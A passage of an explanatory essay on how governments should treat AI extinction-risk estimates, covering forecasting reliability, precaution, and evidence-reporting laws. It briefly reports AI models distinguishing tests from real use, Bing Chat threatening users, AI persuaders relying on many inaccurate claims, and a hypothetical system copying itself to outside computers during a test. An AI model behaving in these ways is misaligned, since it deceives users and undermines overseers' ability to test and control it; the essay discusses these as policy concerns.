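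The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even though their answers were anonymous. Soares was also testing his own talk. A fairer test would randomly assign people to hear either Soares or an equally skilled speaker arguing that the risk is small. If both speakers shifted newcomers' views equally far in opposite directions, being persuaded by either would be almost no evidence about AI.

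### When persuasion and accuracy come apart

Experiments on politics have come closer to that kind of test. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people and AI systems argue for the same ten positions on British policy in online chats. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the positions and prepared for about eight hours. They shifted opinion by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap.

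The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they could provide. They made about 37 checkable claims in an average conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. People were hardly any more likely to say that their partner had lied or made things up when a higher share of the claims in the conversation were inaccurate.

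Earlier experiments with quizzes and conspiracy theories had shown that people can find false conclusions persuasive. These results suggest that this happens partly because people respond to how much a speaker says and can't tell how much of it is true. A policy position isn't true or false in the way a quiz answer is, so these experiments measured the accuracy of the claims, not of the conclusions. The median conversation also lasted only 14 minutes. But even a specialist with weeks to read may be too easily convinced by a long list of premises that nobody can check.

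Most of the persuasion also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience only on the day of the talk, so nobody knows how many of the people who became more worried stayed worried.

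## Whether governments should act on AI extinction probabilities

Governments can't postpone a decision until forecasters agree, because letting companies keep building more capable AI systems is also a decision. After four months of discussion, the median AI expert in the persuasion tournament still gave extinction from AI a probability eight times as high as the median superforecaster did. Ministers have to decide whether either figure justifies restricting what people may build.

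Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, regard all estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction as guesses. They don't mind if academics produce these estimates or companies use them, but they think governments should not use them.

### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. One is to count past cases, as an insurer does with drivers. A different set of past accidents might change the insurer's estimate by 20%, but the estimate would still be accurate enough to set a price. To estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, forecasters have tried counting extinct animal species, upheavals such as the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed many people. None of these counts shows whether anyone will build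 a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also rely on a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. For AI, researchers have tried to use comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power a human-level machine would need. The comparison is loose, and it doesn't help predict whether people could control the machine.

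That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons that tournament participants gave and found mostly speculation that anyone might produce. One reason was that an AI system might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the Earth to make computers run faster. A good forecasting record could still justify trusting such judgements, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any record could show who is good at estimating very small probabilities.

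### Scoring forecasts of rare events

They support this with an example. Forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F and G then give different probabilities for only one event in a hundred, and those differ by less than a percentage point.

Two common ways to score a forecast are the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, and the logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If G's lowest forecast is ε, the average gap between the two forecasters' scores is roughly ε² with the logarithmic score and ε³ with the Brier score. Luck affects both forecasters' scores far more than that. To see a gap through the luck, an evaluator needs a number of forecasts that grows with 1 divided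 by the square of the gap:

logarithmic score: 1 ÷ ε⁴ = 1 ÷ 0.01⁴ = 100 million

Brier score: 1 ÷ ε⁶ = 1 ÷ 0.01⁶ = 1 trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimated rare risks, because F and G forecast different events in their example, so one of them can have an easier set. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough to detect the overestimation with either score. An evaluator could do better still by looking only at the events G put at 1%. G would expect about 20 out of 2,000 such events to happen, but only about 10 would.

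But even this method would need tens of thousands of questions to distinguish a forecaster who estimates 1 in 10,000 from one who correctly estimates 1 in a million. It also tests skill only on kinds of events that happen often enough to be counted. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this prediction, because forecasting elections is too different from forecasting alien landings.

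Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score may push estimates up too, because it infinitely penalizes anyone who gave a 0% chance to an event that then happens. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but leave these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions.

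### What a state owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unlike someone betting on a horse race, a government that banned the release of open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, would have to justify the ban to the companies and researchers who lost by it. They wouldn't have to accept a forecaster's 3% estimate of extinction risk as a justification.

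This is a good argument against treating a bare number as a reason, but it less clearly favours leaving developers free to build what they like. If a company's product might kill people who never agreed to the risk, they can also ask for a justification, and "a forecaster told us 0.38%" is no better an answer to them. So the argument depends on whether the state should start from the freedom to build or the freedom from risks imposed by others. Governments have restricted research on the basis of rough guesses before, as the United States did when it adopted the rules that followed Asilomar, though those restrictions were narrow and most researchers supported them.

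Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but leave the argument for a later essay. A reader commented that people who think nobody can forecast extinction should not be confident about the effect of restrictions either. Comparing risks is sometimes easier than estimating their size. A doctor can know that smoking raises a patient's risk of cancer without knowing how high the risk is. However, doctors learned this by counting past cases, which Narayanan and Kapoor say is impossible for extinction from AI.

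### In defence of stating numbers

Molly Hickman, then working for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that everyone makes claims about the future and that numbers make those claims clearer. When 23 NATO officers said what they understood by phrases such as "almost certainly not", their answers varied widely. Numbers can mislead too, as when Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. But people could see how odd this was only because she gave a figure.

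Numbers also reveal where people disagree, by showing how each would react to the same event. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1 in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. The sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate of extinction to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. The worried person expects such an attack and would raise their estimate only to 10.2%.

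The sceptic's figures can't all be right, though. A 1% chance of moving to 1 in 1,000 already contributes

0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000,

so the sceptic's starting estimate should be at least ten times as high as it is. Nobody could have found this mistake if the sceptic had said "extremely unlikely" each time.

Hickman also points to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Newspapers contradicted each other in the preceding weeks, while the combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. This is a good reason to consult forecasters about wars, but it is weaker support for extinction forecasts, because the Metaculus forecasters could watch the situation change from week to week and soon found out whether they were right. Hickman thinks the exact estimates of extinction matter less to policymakers than the warning signs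 that forecasters identify.

Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that policymakers also need to know how much each policy would change the risk, which a single probability doesn't show. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid heading for the Earth and are sure engineers will deflect it. The probability of disaster is then close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection for that reason. Forecasters of extinction seldom make clear what they assume governments will do.

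### From "we don't know" to "it will be fine"

Scott Alexander calls the step from "we have no idea" to "it will be fine" the safe uncertainty fallacy. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he also considers whether counting possible outcomes could make the step seem reasonable. The result depends on how finely someone divides up the outcomes other than extinction. If extinction is one of perhaps a hundred outcomes, its chance comes out at about 1%, but a more imaginative person could halve that by listing another hundred.

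Treating an unproven danger as zero until someone proves it can be a mistake. Alexander recalls doctors saying that there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet done the studies and there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

Alexander's own rule is that someone who knows nothing about a claim should give it a probability of 50%. This rule can also produce inconsistent probabilities. Suppose someone knows nothing about how AI will turn out and considers three possibilities: it kills everyone, it makes a small group permanent rulers, or it changes little. At most one of these can be true, so they can't all have a 50% chance. Alexander doesn't rely on the rule for his estimate of 33%, which he says came from long thought about the question.

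Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy in its simple form, since they never say that AI is safe. But a government relying on their argument could commit it by taking "the estimates are unreliable" to mean that it can ignore the danger.

### The Challenger launch and the bar for precaution

The philosopher Huw Price puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

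Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The rubber O-rings that sealed joints in its booster rockets had failed after a freezing night. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the boosters, had warned about the seals six months earlier. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to launch, and Thiokol at first recommended a delay. NASA officials reacted with scorn, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. Price calls this a lesson in how not to listen to a safety team.

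NASA's management claimed to aim for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 launch in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed put the rate at about 1 in 100. Suppose that delaying the launch would have cost $10 million, and that losing the shuttle and its crew counts as a loss of $5 billion. Delay would then have been worthwhile if it removed a risk greater than 1 in 500. If the cold added a risk of 1 in 100, NASA should have waited, but if it added only 1 in 100,000, launching made sense. Higher stakes justify precautions against less likely disasters, but someone still has to estimate whether the risk is large enough to act on.

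Price suggests a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI: the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at one in 10 million. With eight billion people at stake, even that risk would mean 800 expected deaths.

A threshold this low might forbid almost anything. If a stranger claims that a new food mixer has a 1 in a million chance of ending humanity, the claimed risk is ten times what Price's standard allows, and the manufacturer can't run ten million trials to prove otherwise. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable, but answers that we should consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. The claim about the mixer can then be dismissed, because nobody who understands mixers is afraid of them. He adds that the worry hardly applies to AI, because leading researchers have given probabilities that are far from tiny.

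Those are the same probabilities Narayanan and Kapoor call guesses. But doubt about them isn't enough to put the risk from AI below Price's bar. If a sceptic divides a 5% estimate by 100 to allow for bias, the result is 0.05%, still 5,000 times the bar. To go below it, the sceptic would need good positive reasons to think AI was safe.

But the same bar applies to other policies. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions could make extinction more likely, and someone else might fear that delay would leave humanity without a defence against a future plague. If a small chance of a huge disaster is enough reason to take a danger seriously, we have to take these dangers seriously too. NASA had an easy alternative in 1986, because nobody thought waiting for warmer weather could kill the crew. Price's principle is therefore a good reason to investigate a danger and take easy precautions. It can't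 show that a government should stop AI development, because that depends on what we would lose by stopping and what other risks stopping would create.

### Separating evidence from ignorance

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests that policymakers ask for more than one number. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

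Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one of the six faces has a star, so the evidence supports a probability of at least 1/6, or about 17%, of rolling one. Lohn calls this Belief. You also know that two faces are blank, so at most four could have stars, and the probability could be as high as 4/6, or about 67%. He calls this Plausibility. The gap between the two, 3/6, is the share of faces you haven't seen. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the faces you have seen have stars.

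Lohn describes any such judgement with three numbers that add up to 100%: the evidence for a claim, the evidence against it, and the remaining ignorance. He calculates a probability by dividing the evidence for the claim by the sum of the evidence for and against it. The table shows how people could mean very different things by "a 25% chance".

| Case | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
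|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 17% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| AI catastrophe, no ignorance | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe, almost total ignorance | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |

A minister who heard only "25%" couldn't tell whether it came from the expert in the second row, who claims to know the actual situation, or the expert in the third, who has almost no evidence.

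The method has serious problems of its own. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If each expert assigns the remaining probability to ignorance, Lohn's method gives a combined Belief of 32%. If they assign it to there being no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. AI experts have also mostly read the same arguments, so they aren't independent, and Lohn recommends a different rule in that case. He admits that the choice of rule can lead to strange results, and that experts would still be trying to put numbers on something nobody can know.

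Governments can't use Plausibility to decide what to do either. Any alarming claim that nobody has investigated will have a Plausibility close to 100%, including the claim about the food mixer. On their own, such high figures show only how little anyone knows, though Lohn suggests that they might motivate stronger action on AI.

The numbers are more useful for deciding whether to find out more. Suppose that you must pay £600 if you roll a star, or £250 to avoid rolling. Your expected loss from rolling is between £100 and £400, so you can't tell which option is cheaper. If you could look at the three hidden faces first, you should roll if you found at most one star and pay if you found two or three. You don't need to agree with anyone about the probability to see that looking is a good idea.

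### The evidence dilemma

Gathering evidence about AI risks takes time, and AI systems become more capable in the meantime. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Testing has also become less reliable, because AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Still, companies have sometimes acted before the evidence was conclusive. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

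More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Kapoor was a writer and Narayanan a senior adviser, alongside people far more worried about extinction. The report doesn't recommend any particular policy.

Other researchers have argued about how much evidence a government should wait for. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard can prevent people from ever getting the evidence. When Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published a report on what went wrong, so outside researchers couldn't learn much. A good safety record can also be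 misleading. Challenger had flown safely nine times before its last launch, but with a 1 in 100 risk on each flight, there was a 91% chance of nine safe flights.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. They complain that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to AI businesses. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't show that the argument is wrong. The tobacco comparison is selective, because it comes from a list of cases where the danger turned out to be real. Industries have presumably also asked for more evidence about dangers that didn't exist, but historians rarely write about those cases.

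Casper and colleagues' best argument rests on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules limit how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because process rules reduce that ignorance.

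The two sides have since moved closer together. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, say that policy must help produce evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts can be a reason to produce it faster. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends that governments set up reporting by the leading developers. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence should be necessary for stricter rules.

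### Laws that require evidence

The European Union passed its AI Act in March 2024, and South Korea passed its AI Basic Act that December. Neither had to settle the probability of extinction to ask developers for information. The table shows Casper and colleagues' assessment of some of the duties in each place, as of February 2025.

| Duty | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Register advanced systems with the government | Yes | Yes |
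| Assess the risks and report the results | Yes | Yes |
| Have independent outsiders assess the risks | Partly | Partly |
| Monitor systems after release and report on them | Yes | No |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | No |
| Let courts compare a developer's safety documents with its competitors' | No | No |

A government has to decide which systems such duties cover. It can set a threshold for development cost or computing power, but both are poor measures of danger. Casper and colleagues reply that if the duty is only to register a system, the worst result of a badly chosen threshold is that some harmless companies fill in extra forms.

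Critics object that the full set of duties would be a burden. Casper and colleagues answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding parts, such as risk assessments. That is a fair answer for those three, but a small company without a legal department would find the same paperwork much harder. Critics also fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this happens and can harm the industry, but say it would be strange to protect a democracy from information about the products it uses.

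Companies also have a reason not to look for problems. Lawyers often advise them against writing down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A duty to report known risks could make this worse by rewarding companies that run few tests. Casper and colleagues therefore want courts to be able to compare developers' documents, so that a company with unusually thin records would look negligent. No government they examined had done this. Outside assessors would also help, but even the European Union required them only in part.

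Enforcement is another weak point. The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act begin on 2 August 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary by the British think tank BISI on the report of the same name. BISI doubts whether the Act can close the gap between what AI systems can do and the safeguards on them.

Even honest and complete reports might not bring people much closer to agreement about the risk of extinction, since the participants in the adversarial collaboration couldn't think of any finding before 2030 that would. A reporting law also doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous system. If a report is alarming, the government still has to decide whether it is alarming enough to justify acting, while the company that wrote it waits to release its product.

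A government could make that decision easier by announcing in advance which findings would lead to which restrictions. People who disagree about the probability of extinction might still agree, for example, that if a system copies itself to outside computers during a test, the company must show that it has fixed the problem before releasing the system.
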